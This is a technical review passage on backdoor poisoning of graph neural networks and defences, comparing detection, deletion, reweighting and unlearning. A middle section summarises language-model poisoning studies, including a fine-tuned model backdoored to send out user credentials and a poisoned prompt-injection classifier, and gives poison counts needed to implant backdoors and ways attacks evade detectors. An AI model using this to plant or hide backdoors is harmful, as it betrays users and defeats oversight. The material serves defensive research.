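The GCleaner paper and *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which presents a cleaning method called GraphNAD, both vary the poisoning rate on AIDS from 1% to 9% in steps of two percentage points. In both, the ASR without a defence rises with the poisoning rate. But the lowest rate gives 16 poisoned graphs out of 1,600, so neither paper tests a training set with only 8.

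The two papers also report different results for what should be the same attacks. Both poisoned 5% of the graphs, used triggers a fifth the size of the average graph, trained the same type of GNN by default and averaged five runs. Sub-BA had an ASR of 96% in the GCleaner paper and 81% in the GraphNAD paper, and Motif-BA had 96% and 78%. A threshold from one paper may not hold even for another team using the same dataset.

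The attacker may also have changed fewer labels than the number of poisoned graphs suggests. In both papers, the target label on AIDS is that of the larger class, which has 1,600 of the 2,000 graphs. If an attacker picked 80 training graphs at random, about 64 would already have the target label, and the model could fit those without using the trigger. Only one or two of 8 randomly missed graphs would then have a changed label, compared with all 8 if the attacker had picked only from the smaller class.

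Earlier attack papers are of limited help. Zhang and colleagues (2020), who introduced Sub-BA, treat the poisoning rate as one of four settings, along with the trigger's size, density and generation method. The original GTA tests varied the share of the user's data that the attacker held, from 0.2% to 5%. This differs from the poisoning rate because the GTA attacker alters the model's weights directly.

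Trigger size can matter more than the amount of poisoned data. *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) found this in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. In one setting, doubling the trigger size raised the attack success rate from 9% to 80%. So 8 graphs with large triggers could do more damage than a larger number of graphs with small ones.

Node classification offers the best evidence that a handful of examples can be enough. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, the Praetorian paper, tests attacks on Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, using 10 victim nodes. The attacker attaches a trigger to each of these training nodes and gives the node the target label. The ASR was 98% for GTA and 94% for both UGBA and DPGBA, but 50% for SBA (another name for Sub-BA). The 10 victims are about 0.5% of the nodes in the training graph, close to the 0.55%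 in the screening example, although their share of the labelled nodes may be higher.

Increasing the number of victims from 10 to 160 raised DPGBA's ASR only from 92% to 99%, whereas enlarging the trigger from one node to five, with 10 victims throughout, raised it from 75% to 97%. The ASR was already near its maximum with 10 victims, the smallest number tested, so any threshold lies below that.

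### What happened after deletion and retraining

The same paper also tests deleting the detected poison and retraining. Across four attacks and four datasets, Praetorian found 95% of victim nodes and 91% of trigger nodes on average. When a version of Praetorian only deleted those nodes and retrained normally, the attacks still had an average ASR of 66%, compared with 85% without a defence.

Residual poison probably cannot explain all of the 66% average ASR after deletion, so this result is weaker evidence of its danger than it looks. In 6 of the 16 combinations of attack and dataset, Praetorian found every victim and every trigger node, so deletion should have left no poison. The other ten had an average ASR of 79% before any defence. Retraining could have raised the ASR in those ten by reinforcing the remaining poison, but if their ASR did not rise, the six poison-free cases must have averaged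 at least 44% after deletion.

A likely reason is that some triggers work without a backdoor. Attacks such as GTA and DPGBA optimise their triggers to change predictions, and a well-optimised trigger can mislead a model trained on clean data. For example, the paper reports that a model trained on a clean graph reached only 66% accuracy on a graph containing triggers from an adaptive version of DPGBA. The 66% average ASR after deletion therefore combines the effects of the remaining poison and the triggers themselves. Separating the two would require measuring the ASR of a model trained without poison.

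### Missed graphs are not a random sample

A detector with 90% recall misses the tenth of the poisoned graphs whose scores look normal. Because the missed graphs are not a random sample, they can be either more or less dangerous than the same number of poisoned graphs chosen at random.

Missed graphs are more dangerous when the detector misses them because their triggers blend in. These graphs can link the trigger to the target label as strongly as the ones the detector caught. The attacker can then use the same kind of trigger at test time, when it may also get past a filter on incoming graphs. Against Nguyen and colleagues' ChemBack attack, for example, an outlier filter was far less effective when the poisoned molecules resembled clean members of the target class.

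Missed graphs are less dangerous if the detector missed them because the model hardly uses the trigger to classify them. Praetorian found only 70% of SBA's trigger nodes and 76% of GTA's on the PubMed network. The paper gives two reasons for the misses. Some triggers affected the victim through a single node, which left few internal correlations to detect. Some victims already had the target label, so hiding the trigger barely changed the prediction. These victims are hard to detect, but learning the trigger also does little to help the model classify them.

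The paper builds a clean-label version of DPGBA that attaches one trigger node to each victim, to test both weaknesses together. The last column of the table follows from the number of victims and Praetorian's recall.

| Victim nodes | ASR without a defence | Victims Praetorian found | Victims missed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 28% | 7 |
| 20 | 71% | 33% | 13 |
| 40 | 67% | 61% | 16 |
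| 80 | 62% | 81% | 15 |
| 160 | 81% | 90% | 16 |

This attack was harder to detect than ordinary DPGBA but also weaker. With 10 victims, its ASR was 54%, compared with 92% for ordinary DPGBA. However, poison can be both hard to detect and effective. A clean-label version of UGBA with one trigger node per victim reached an ASR of 92% with 10 victims, and Praetorian missed 16% of them.

Recall also depends on how much poison there is. As the number of victims grew from 20 to 160, recall rose from 33% to 90%, while the number missed stayed between 13 and 16. A defender who measured recall with 160 victims and assumed the same 90% for 20 would expect to miss 2 but would actually miss 13. Praetorian still cut the ASR to almost zero with 40 or more victims, but it also trains the model against the nodes it finds, so the low ASR does not show that the missed nodes were harmless.

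Other detectors may have the same problem with small amounts of poison. RIGBD, which looks for nodes whose predictions change when it randomly drops edges, left UGBA with an ASR of 0.4% in a test with 40 victims, but 92% in a test with 10. The second test also changed a setting that controls which edges are pruned, so the smaller number of victims may not be the only cause.

### Count and share in other kinds of model

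The AIDS sweeps cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned graphs from the effect of their share of the training set, because the training set stays the same size and both rise together. Language model experiments have varied the two separately. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The number of poisoned documents needed to implant a backdoor stayed nearly constant, at about 250, across these model and dataset sizes. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

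In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but their threshold was much higher. They fine-tuned a language model to send out a user's credentials whenever the system date fell in 2026. Over 161 training runs, they varied the poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the clean ones from 795 to 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and neither did runs in which 750 poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

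Pallakonda and colleagues counted a backdoor as installed only if the ASR was at least 90%, so a run below that threshold could still be unsafe. Chance also played a large part near the boundary. Four runs with the same amounts of poisoned and clean data, but different random seeds, had ASRs ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses differed by no more than 0.007, so a defender could not have used the loss to tell which runs had learned the backdoor.

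The clean examples mainly affected how often the backdoored models misbehaved without the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. After screening, clean graphs vastly outnumber the remaining poisoned ones. If graph models behave the same way, a backdoor that survives screening would rarely be noticeable on clean inputs.

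A classifier can need far fewer poisoned examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) poisoned the training data of adapters, small sets of weights added to a language model to fit it to a new task. The task was to flag prompts containing malicious instructions, and the clean training set had 546 examples. With a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, the ASR was 0% with 5 poisoned examples, 2% with 10, 31% with 15, 73% with 20 and 100% with 25.

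In Lelle's experiments, those figures depended on the model and the trigger. A model with 7 billion parameters reached an ASR of 58% with 5 poisoned examples and was close to its maximum ASR by 15. With the smaller model, 25 examples gave an ASR of only 53% when the adapter had half the capacity, and 79% when the trigger was a longer phrase of common words. A defender who finds a safe number of missed graphs for a small GNN therefore cannot assume that the same number is safe for a larger one.

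These thresholds range from about 5 examples to more than 750, so none can be applied directly to graphs. Lelle's threshold may be the closest guide, because a graph classifier also only has to switch between a few labels, whereas the *SilentCall* model has to write a complete command. If the number of poisoned graphs also matters more than their share of the training set, adding clean graphs after screening will not offset the poisoned ones that remain.

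Screening can still be enough when the poisoned samples stand out. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, studied CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Poisoning roughly 230 of about 2.3 million pairs (0.01%) gave an ASR of 100%. When they removed the 10% of pairs that looked most like outliers and retrained from scratch, the ASR fell below 1% for most triggers.

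The low poisoning rate helped this detector. When poisoned images are rare, their nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation are clean images, which lie far away, so the poisoned ones look isolated. At higher rates they become each other's neighbours and stand out less. Praetorian's recall, by contrast, fell when there was less poison. A defender therefore needs to know how each detector behaves at low rates.

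### How to find out for a particular dataset

Residual poison can be enough to implant a backdoor, but it is not always enough. The answer depends on the dataset, model, trigger and detector, so a defender has to measure it. For the AIDS example, the experiment could work like this:

1. Choose an attack, poison 80 of the 1,600 training graphs, run the detector and record which poisoned graphs it misses.
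2. Take the 1,444 clean graphs that survive screening and add 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 80 poisoned graphs. Train the model intended for deployment on each set, for the full length of training.
3. For 2, 4, 8 and 16, do this once with poisoned graphs chosen at random from the 80 and once with graphs the detector missed.
4. Repeat everything with about ten random seeds, choosing new graphs each time, and record the ASR and clean accuracy of every run.

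One round of screening yields only about 8 misses, so the defender would need to repeat the first step with new poisoned graphs to collect 16. The runs with 0 and 80 poisoned graphs need only one version each. With 0, the ASR measures how often the trigger works without a backdoor, and with 80, it shows whether the attack works at all. In total, there are ten conditions and about 100 training runs, which is feasible for a small GNN.

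The average ASR could be misleading. If half the runs learn the backdoor completely and the other half do not learn it at all, the average is about 50%, although no single model has an ASR near 50%. The test set is also small. If the target label belongs to the larger class, only about 80 of the 400 test graphs count towards the ASR, so an ASR near 50% in a single run has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

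If the graphs the detector misses produce a higher ASR than the same number of randomly chosen poisoned graphs, the detector is missing the more dangerous ones. If they produce a lower ASR, it is mostly missing weak ones. To check whether the number of poisoned graphs or their share of the training set matters, the defender can repeat the runs that used 8 poisoned graphs with half as many clean graphs, which doubles the share without changing the number.

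The results also show what recall the detector needs. Suppose 4 missed graphs leave the ASR at the level of the poison-free runs, but 8 raise it. With 80 poisoned graphs in the original set, the detector would need a recall of at least 95% to miss no more than 4. This figure applies only to the attacks in the experiment, and a real attacker may use a trigger that works with fewer graphs.

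## Training when only some of the poison has been found

Defenders normally delete the examples that screening flags. Any poisoned examples it missed stay in the training set, where even a few can implant the backdoor. The flagged examples show roughly what the trigger looks like, so the defender can instead keep them and train the model not to give them the attacker's label. Missed triggers usually resemble the detected ones, so this can weaken the whole backdoor.

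Each way of treating flagged examples amounts to a choice of weights in the training loss

$$L = \sum_i a_i \, \ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's error on example $i$ and $a_i$ is that example's weight. In ordinary training every weight is 1. Deletion gives flagged examples a weight of 0, and reweighting gives them something between 0 and 1. Unlearning gives them a negative weight, usually −1, so training raises the model's error on them.

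### Low loss as a sign of poison

Yige Li and colleagues introduced anti-backdoor learning (ABL) for image models in 2021. It has two stages. The first minimises the average of

$$\text{sign}(\ell_i - \gamma) \, \ell_i$$

The sign is 1 when an example's loss is above the threshold $\gamma$ and −1 when it is below, so training pushes each loss back towards $\gamma$. As with XGBD's trap loss, only poisoned examples should fall well below the threshold. The defender isolates a fixed share of examples with the lowest loss, then continues training with those examples' losses weighted by −1 and the rest by 1.

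Whether this works on graphs depends on whether GNNs learn triggers faster than ordinary features. Different parts of the GCleaner paper support opposite answers. In *MADE*, Lin, Li and Wang (2024) tracked the loss over the first ten passes through a protein dataset and saw little difference between poisoned and clean graphs. They also used GTA to poison 10% of the graphs in four datasets and isolated 10%, so a random selection would be about 10% poisoned.

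| Dataset | Poisoned share of the graphs ABL isolated | Poisoned share of the graphs MADE isolated |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 34% | 82% |
| PROTEINS | 90% | 94% |
| PROTEINS_full | 10% | 92% |
| ENZYMES | 93% | 94% |

ABL's isolation step did no better than chance on PROTEINS_full but worked well on PROTEINS and ENZYMES. However, in Guan and colleagues' early-loss test, most of the lowest-loss graphs in ENZYMES were clean. How well low early loss identifies poisoned graphs therefore seems to depend more on the dataset, the attack and the length of the warm-up than on anything about graphs in general.

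MADE first isolates graphs whose homophily, the average similarity between the features of linked nodes, is more than one standard deviation from the dataset's average. It then fills any remaining places in the isolated set with low-loss graphs. In the AIDS dataset, homophily averaged 0.98 for clean graphs and 0.85 for poisoned ones, because GTA's trigger nodes did not resemble their neighbours.

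That cutoff depends on how much poison there is, because poisoned graphs increase the standard deviation. Suppose homophily is normally distributed in both clean and poisoned graphs, with the averages and spreads that Lin and colleagues report for AIDS. If 160 of 1,600 graphs were poisoned, the homophily test would flag about 140 poisoned graphs and about 2 clean ones. If only 16 were poisoned, it would flag about 15 poisoned graphs and more than 150 clean ones. An attack that keeps trigger nodes similar to their neighbours, as UGBA does, would weaken the signal further, and the graph-classification experiments used only the GTA attack.

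Isolating poisoned graphs accurately does not guarantee a usable model. On ENZYMES, 93% of the graphs ABL isolated were poisoned, yet its models reached only 16.67% accuracy with all three GNN architectures, the same as guessing among six equally common classes. ABL's second stage, which raises the loss on whole graphs, seems to have destroyed the model. A low ASR would mean little here, since a model that has stopped working may no longer respond to the trigger either.

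ABL also gave mixed results on node classification. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* that it left ASRs between 11% and 87%, depending on the attack and dataset. They add that the defender has to choose how much data to isolate without knowing how much is poisoned, and that isolating too much lowers clean accuracy.

### Predictions that depend on a single connection

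Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose RIGBD, a defence that looks for nodes whose predictions change when they lose a few edges. An attacker usually connects a trigger to its victim by one or a few edges. Removing those edges should sharply change the prediction for the victim. A clean node usually has several neighbours that support its label, so losing some of them should matter less.

Testing every edge separately is slow and fails when two edges attach the trigger, because removing either one leaves the other in place. RIGBD removes edges at random instead:

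1. Train a detection model on the poisoned graph and record its prediction for every labelled node.
2. Remove each edge with probability 0.5, predict again, and restore the edges. Do this 20 times.
3. Score each node by how much its prediction changed, and sort the nodes from highest to lowest.
4. Take the label of the top node as the target label. Go down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels, and flag every node above those two.
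5. Train a new model that gives the flagged nodes a low probability of the target label.

The score for node $i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{KL}(p_i, p_i^{k})$$

Here $p_i$ is the original prediction, $p_i^{k}$ is the prediction in round $k$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If two edges attach a trigger, each round removes both with probability 0.25, so the chance that no round in 20 removes both is about 0.3%. On OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, ten random rounds took 0.09 seconds, while testing edges one at a time took 43 seconds.

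The detection model uses only the features of a node's neighbours, not the node's own. Every neighbour is equally likely to remain, so the combined signal from a clean node's neighbours stays the same on average. If the model also used the node's own features, they would count for more whenever neighbours were removed, and clean predictions would shift too.

Clean nodes with few neighbours could still look suspicious. On Cora, clean nodes with one to three neighbours had average scores between 0.5 and 0.7, while poisoned nodes averaged 12.7. The gap was smaller on three graphs where linked nodes often belong to different classes. On one of them, Wisconsin, clean nodes with two neighbours averaged 1.9 and poisoned nodes averaged 6.1.

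The stopping rule doesn't need a clean set or an estimate of the poisoning rate, but it does depend on the classes being reasonably balanced. If scores were unrelated to labels, as might happen in a clean graph, the rule would flag about 5 nodes on average in a dataset with two equal classes. If 80% of nodes shared the top node's label, it would flag about 29 before reaching two nodes in a row with other labels.

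The final model minimises

$$\sum_{\text{flagged}} \log p_i(y_t) + \sum_{\text{others}} \ell_i$$

where $p_i(y_t)$ is the probability it gives the target label $y_t$ for node $i$. Since the ordinary loss on a flagged node with that label is $-\log p_i(y_t)$, the first sum is the same as a weight of −1.

Zhang and colleagues tested RIGBD against the GTA, UGBA and DPGBA attacks on six datasets and measured an ASR of at most 0.34%. Clean accuracy was at most 1.1 points below the undefended model's. The ASR was close to zero even where RIGBD found only 70% of GTA's victims on Flickr, a network of images, and 66% of DPGBA's in one test on PubMed.

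### What unlearning achieves that deletion cannot

Zhang and colleagues also measured the best result that deletion could achieve with a perfect detector. They removed every DPGBA trigger from the training data and trained a model on what remained. The ASR was still 35% on Cora and 5.4% on OGB-arxiv, compared with 14% and 2.5% for choosing classes at random. Some attacks still succeeded because the triggers resemble neighbours that nodes of the target class normally have. RIGBD reduced the ASR on Cora to 0.01% by training the model to resist the triggers.

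Unlearning may need only a small share of the poisoned nodes. In another test, Zhang and colleagues weakened the detector by removing only 10% of edges in each of two rounds. The detector found about 98 of the 565 poisoned nodes in OGB-arxiv (17.4%). Deleting those nodes left the ASR at about 80%, but unlearning them reduced it to 1.86%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the detector had found the most effective triggers, so countering those also dealt with the weaker ones. A better explanation may be that the flagged nodes were almost a random sample of the poisoned ones. If one edge attaches each trigger, two rounds of randomly removing 10% of edges would remove that edge at least once for 19% of the poisoned nodes, close to the 17.4% the detector found. In that case, unlearning about a sixth of the poison would have been enough to disable the rest.

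This is better than we would expect from a simple count. If every poisoned node had an equally large effect on the model's weight for the trigger, the 467 missed nodes would outweigh the 98 flagged ones. Real networks can also fit the missed nodes in other ways, such as by memorising their individual features, and may do so when the trigger no longer reliably predicts the label.

### Why tests of RIGBD disagree

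Other teams have not reproduced RIGBD's near-zero results. *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports ASRs between 5.5% and 12.8% with RIGBD, and *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* reports an average of 55%. When RIGBD was tested against DPGBA on Cora with 10 poisoned nodes, the ASR was 0.05% in the original paper, 12.3% in the test by Zhao and colleagues, and 75.5% in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*.

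*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* offers two explanations, that RIGBD fails against small attacks and that it struggles when several edges attach each trigger. Neither accounts for the results on Cora, because the number of poisoned nodes was the same in all three tests and, as the paper notes, DPGBA attached its triggers to Cora by a single edge. On OGB-arxiv, three edges attached each trigger, but 20 rounds at RIGBD's usual rate would remove all three in the same round at least once for about 93% of victims.

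The cause is more likely a difference in how the teams trained the attack or set up the defence. Defenders can't assume RIGBD will match its published ASR on their own data, so they should test it there with a known trigger.

### Combining two signals in Praetorian

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* introduced the Praetorian defence in May 2026. Praetorian looks for the trigger nodes as well as the victims. A trigger has to influence its victim strongly enough to change the prediction. An attacker can spread that influence over several trigger nodes or concentrate it in one or two, and Praetorian has a score for each case.

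The internal-correlation score comes from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. Praetorian hides a node's features $x_i$, and the autoencoder predicts them from the rest of the graph as $x_i'$. The score is

$$S_{\text{int}}(i) = \frac{1}{(1 - \cos(x_i, x_i'))^{3}}$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two feature vectors point the same way. Trigger nodes that follow a repeated pattern are easy to predict from one another and get high scores. The outlier detector that defeated UGBA used reconstruction in the opposite way, discarding the nodes it reconstructed worst.

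The external-influence score measures what happens to a node's neighbours when Praetorian hides that node's features:

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \big( \text{KL}(y_j, \bar{y}_j) + \text{JS}(y_j, \bar{y}_j) \big)$$

$N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of $i$, and $y_j$ and $\bar{y}_j$ are the predictions for neighbour $j$ before and after the change. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded variant of KL divergence.

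On OGB-arxiv, internal correlation alone found none of GTA's victims and left the attack with a success rate of 96%. External influence alone found none of UGBA's victims and left that attack with a success rate of 99%. Praetorian adds the two scores, giving more weight to the one that flags more victims and triggers when used alone.

To turn node scores into a list of victims, Praetorian passes each node's score along its edges, so a trigger node raises the score of the victim it is attached to. It then checks whether the training nodes' scores form two separate groups. If they do, it places the cutoff at the largest gap between neighbouring scores in the top 10%. If they don't, it flags nothing and trains the model normally, which avoids unnecessary unlearning on a clean dataset.

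Praetorian uses labels only after this point. It keeps a group of high-scoring nodes if at least five of them share a label. If it finds one such group, it treats that label as the target and continues down the list until it reaches several nodes in a row with other labels. It then searches near the victims for trigger nodes with equally high scores. The minimum of five filters out noise, but an attack with only four victims would normally go undetected. The smallest tests used 10 victims.

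The final loss is

$$L = \sum_{\text{kept nodes}} \ell_i + \sum_{\text{victims and triggers}} \log p_i(c)$$

where $c$ is the suspected target label. The first sum uses the graph without the flagged nodes, so the model learns its normal task from data that is mostly clean. The second uses the original graph, where the triggers are still attached and the model can learn to stop responding to them. Unlearning on the victims alone left a higher ASR than unlearning on both victims and triggers.

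In the tests where deletion alone left an average ASR of 66%, Praetorian with unlearning left 0.55%. On average, it found 94.57% of the victim nodes, and 98.5% of the nodes it flagged as victims were victims. Clean accuracy was 0.62 points lower than for a model trained on clean data. GNNGuard, an older defence that gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, had the next lowest average ASR, at 35%.

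The OGB-arxiv tests had 565 victims, so a recall of 94.57% would leave about 31 undetected. Actual recall on this dataset was almost 100% against SBA but 86.6% against DPGBA, which means detection missed about 76 victims in the DPGBA test. Even so, the ASR against DPGBA was 0.00% after unlearning.

### The trade-off for an attacker who knows the defence

An attacker can try to weaken both of Praetorian's signals by adding random noise to the features of multi-node triggers, which disrupts their internal pattern, and by poisoning many victims so that no single trigger needs much influence. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* tests this on Cora and PubMed. To reach an ASR of 80% after the defence, the attacker needed at least 80 victims or very large triggers, and clean accuracy then fell by more than 10 points. With 40 victims or fewer, the ASR stayed below 20%.

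The opposite approach, a clean-label attack with one trigger node per victim, barely affected clean accuracy, but its ASR after the defence never exceeded 18.1%. The attacker could therefore get a high ASR or normal clean accuracy, but none of the tested attacks achieved both.

A large fall in accuracy reveals the attack only if the defender knows what accuracy to expect. A defender training on a new dataset may have no earlier result to compare with and could blame the low accuracy on the data or the architecture.

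An attacker may also be satisfied with making the model less accurate. In another test, the attacker knew the whole defence and used it to design the triggers. Praetorian reduced the ASR from 98% to 0%, but clean accuracy was only 68% on Cora, where models trained on clean data reach about 84%.

Praetorian also includes a proof that any trigger with enough influence must be detectable from its internal correlation, its external influence or both. The proof applies to ideal measures of these two properties, but the defence estimates them with an autoencoder and a trained classifier. An attacker who found a weakness in those estimates could still escape detection.

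### Correcting a trained model from a partial list

ABL, RIGBD and Praetorian all act during training, but a defender may discover some of the poison only after the model is finished. Corrective unlearning removes the effects of bad training data from a model when the defender has identified only part of that data. Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2025) developed Cognac, a corrective unlearning method for GNNs, in *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*. Cognac starts from the trained weights but still needs the training graph, so it can't help someone who has received only a model.

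Cognac first finds the nodes that the known bad nodes have affected most. It inverts the bad nodes' features, changing each 0 to 1 and each 1 to 0, and selects the nearby nodes whose outputs change most. For each affected node $v$, it picks an unaffected neighbour $p$ and a known bad node $n$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma(z_v \cdot z_p) - \log \sigma(-z_v \cdot z_n)$$

Here $z$ is the model's internal vector for a node, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is contrastive, so it pulls some pairs of vectors together and pushes others apart. If both dot products are 2, the loss is 2.25. If training lowers the second product to −2, the loss falls to 0.25, because $v$'s vector now resembles its good neighbour's but not the bad node's.

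Cognac alternates this step with two others. One raises the loss on the labels of the known bad nodes (gradient ascent), and the other lowers the loss on the remaining data (gradient descent). It uses both because ascent alone would make the model forget useful information, while descent alone would reinforce the undiscovered bad data. The ascent and descent steps have separate optimisers and learning rates, and Kolipaka and colleagues usually got better results with a lower rate for ascent.

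The main tests of Cognac use labels swapped between two classes or false edges added between nodes of two classes, rather than backdoors. Cognac received between 5% and 100% of the manipulated items. On Cora, the label swaps affected about 222 training nodes, so 5% is only 11 nodes.

Kolipaka and colleagues compare Cognac with a new model trained after deleting the known bad items, and with an oracle trained on fully corrected data, which no real defender would have. With 5% of the bad data known, Cognac recovered most of the oracle's accuracy on the two affected classes and generally beat retraining, by more than 10 percentage points on OGB-arxiv. Retraining does badly in these tests because, like deletion after weak screening, it leaves the undetected bad data in the training set.

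The repair can lower accuracy on other classes. In one test on a network of computer-science authors, Cognac raised accuracy on the affected classes from 44% to 79%, compared with 90% for the oracle. Accuracy on the other classes fell from 90% to 82%. On Cora, Cognac was more accurate than the oracle on the affected classes (75.5% against 71.1%) but four points less accurate on the others, so part of its lead may come from favouring the affected classes.

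Kolipaka and colleagues' tuning may also have improved the method's results. For each test, they tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best average accuracy on affected and unaffected classes in a validation set. This requires knowing which classes the manipulation affected and having correct labels for them. For a backdoor, the affected inputs are those that carry the trigger, so a defender would need a good idea of what the trigger is.

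In an appendix, Kolipaka and colleagues report a test closer to a backdoor. They set certain features to 1 on randomly chosen nodes of one class and gave them all the same false label. The table shows accuracy on the affected class.

| Dataset | Poisoned model | Retraining | Cognac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos (products bought together) | 33.9% | 92.0% | 91.1% |
| Cora | 25.6% | 46.9% | 78.2% |
| CS (computer-science authors) | 0.0% | 92.8% | 93.6% |

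On Cora, Cognac did far better than retraining, but on the other two datasets it did about the same. The trigger was a pattern in node features, not an added subgraph, and the results give accuracy instead of attack success rate (ASR). They suggest that Cognac could help against backdoors, but it has not been tested against attacks such as UGBA or DPGBA.

### Poisoned examples that are mostly clean

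A poisoned molecule still consists mainly of ordinary atoms and bonds. If training raises the loss on the whole graph, the model may also unlearn this ordinary structure. In Lin and colleagues' test on PROTEINS, accuracy had fallen by more than 15% by the time unlearning whole graphs had removed the backdoor.

MADE therefore learns a mask that weakens suspicious edges inside each graph. It compares each node's internal vector with those of its neighbours and leaves edges at full strength if they connect nodes that match their neighbours best. It weights the other edges by the similarity of the nodes they connect. The mask also works on new graphs, so MADE uses it to filter inputs at test time.

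MADE still uses an unlearning term for the isolated graphs, but the term is the probability $p$ of the suspect label instead of $\log p$. This changes how strongly training keeps lowering that label's score after the model has stopped predicting it. In a two-class model, the gradient with respect to the score has size $1 - p$ with the logarithm and $p(1 - p)$ without it. When $p$ is 1%, these are 0.99 and 0.0099. MADE's term then has almost no further effect, while the logarithmic loss used by RIGBD, Praetorian and Cognac keeps lowering the score at nearly full strength, which could damage normal performance.

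MADE's average ASR against GTA was 2.7% on AIDS and zero on the other three graph-classification datasets. Its average accuracy on AIDS was 93.9%, compared with 96.4% for the undefended models.

In node classification, a poisoned node can still help the model classify its neighbours. Kolipaka and colleagues ran Cognac on Cora both with the mislabelled nodes removed and with them left in the graph, unlearning only their features and labels. With the full list of mislabelled nodes, keeping them gave 77% accuracy on the affected classes and removing them gave 69%. With a quarter of the list, removing them was slightly better, at 68% versus 65%. The case for keeping nodes applies to real nodes with wrong labels, not to trigger nodes added by an attacker, which have no useful place in the graph.

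### Choosing between deletion, reweighting and unlearning

The earlier screening example, in which a detector flagged 72 of 80 poisoned graphs, missed 8, and also flagged 76 clean ones, shows how the choices differ. If every poisoned graph pushes the model equally hard towards learning the trigger, the total push is $8 + 72a$, where $a$ is the weight of each flagged graph.

| Treatment of flagged graphs | Weight | Push towards the trigger | Effect on the 76 clean graphs |
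|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 80 | None |
| Reweighting | 0.1 | 15.2 | They count for a tenth as much |
| Deletion | 0 | 8 | The model loses them |
| Unlearning | −1 | −64 | The model learns to reject their correct labels |

Unlearning is the only option that actively counteracts the trigger, but it makes false alarms much more harmful. More than half of the flagged graphs in this example are clean, so unlearning all of them would be risky. RIGBD and Praetorian can use unlearning because their precision is usually above 90%. A defender with a less precise detector could unlearn only the most suspicious graphs and delete the doubtful ones. The RIGBD test with 17.4% recall suggests that unlearning a small share of the poisoned graphs can be enough.

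Unlearning is harder to justify against clean-label attacks, because the poisoned examples belong to the target class and teaching the model to reject that label could harm its normal performance. When Praetorian was used against the single-node clean-label version of DPGBA, clean accuracy fell by two to three points with 40 or 80 victims but hardly at all with 160.

Deletion makes more sense when data is plentiful and the trigger does not work on a clean model. Zhao and colleagues' defence, MAD, deletes nodes and edges that look abnormal on any of three tests: for unusually varied feature values, for linked nodes with very different internal vectors, and for unusually confident predictions. It doesn't rely on changed labels, so it can also detect clean-label attacks. The ASR against MAD was at most 3.8% in all their experiments, which included a clean-label version of UGBA.

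MAD achieves this by deleting far more than the poison. On Cora, each test removes the most suspicious 3%, which is about 81 of 2,708 nodes for each of the two node tests. Ten triggers of three nodes contain only 30. Accuracy hardly fell on these large graphs, but similar deletions might reduce it more on a small set of molecules. The results also depend on the thresholds. When Zhao and colleagues varied the threshold for confident predictions, the ASR ranged from under 1% to over 80%.

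With MAD, DPGBA's attack success rate on Cora is 0.5%, which is hard to reconcile with the 35% that Zhang and colleagues measured after removing every trigger from the training data. Zhao and colleagues may have used triggers whose success depended more on the backdoor. If the attack success rate is already high on a model trained without poison, deleting poisoned training data cannot solve the problem.

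Reweighting suits a detector that gives reliable scores but no clear cutoff. CoGBD, a defence from May 2026, uses soft reweighting of this kind. Any positive weight on a flagged poisoned graph leaves it more influence than deletion would, so reweighting can do better only by also reducing the influence of poisoned graphs just below the cutoff. If the 8 missed graphs had a weight of 0.5 and the 72 flagged ones had a weight of 0.02, the poison's total weight would be about 5.4, compared with 8 after deletion. Clean graphs with similar scores would lose influence too, but the model could still learn something from them.

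## Why screening data cannot repair a trained model

Once a model is trained, its prediction for a new graph depends only on that graph and the weights learned from the training data. Deleting a poisoned graph from the dataset after training does not change those weights.

Deleting poisoned graphs after training does not change the model's weights. In the simplified score for the target label, $z(G) = s(G) + w\,t(G)$, suppose 80 poisoned graphs have raised the trigger's weight $w$ to 6, and the ordinary parts of some graph give $s(G) = -3$. The model then gives the target label a probability of 5% without the trigger and 95% with it. If the defender finds and deletes all 80 poisoned graphs, $w$ is still 6 and the probability with the trigger is still 95%.

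Detecting poisoned graphs, even perfectly, does not change a model that has already been trained. The defender still has to change the model's weights, for example by retraining on the remaining data or by passing the flagged graphs to an unlearning method such as Cognac. However, Kolipaka and colleagues found that earlier graph unlearning methods failed even with a full list of the manipulated data.

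*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) distinguishes defenders who hold a small set of examples with the true trigger from those who have only clean data. Both need full access to the weights. Successful screening can reveal the trigger and put a defender in the first, stronger position, but only if the training data contained the trigger.

### When the supplier's data is missing or clean

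A supplier may release a pre-trained model without its training data, which leaves nothing to screen. The supplier can also release clean data with a backdoored model, because attacks such as GTA (Xi et al.) can alter the weights directly.

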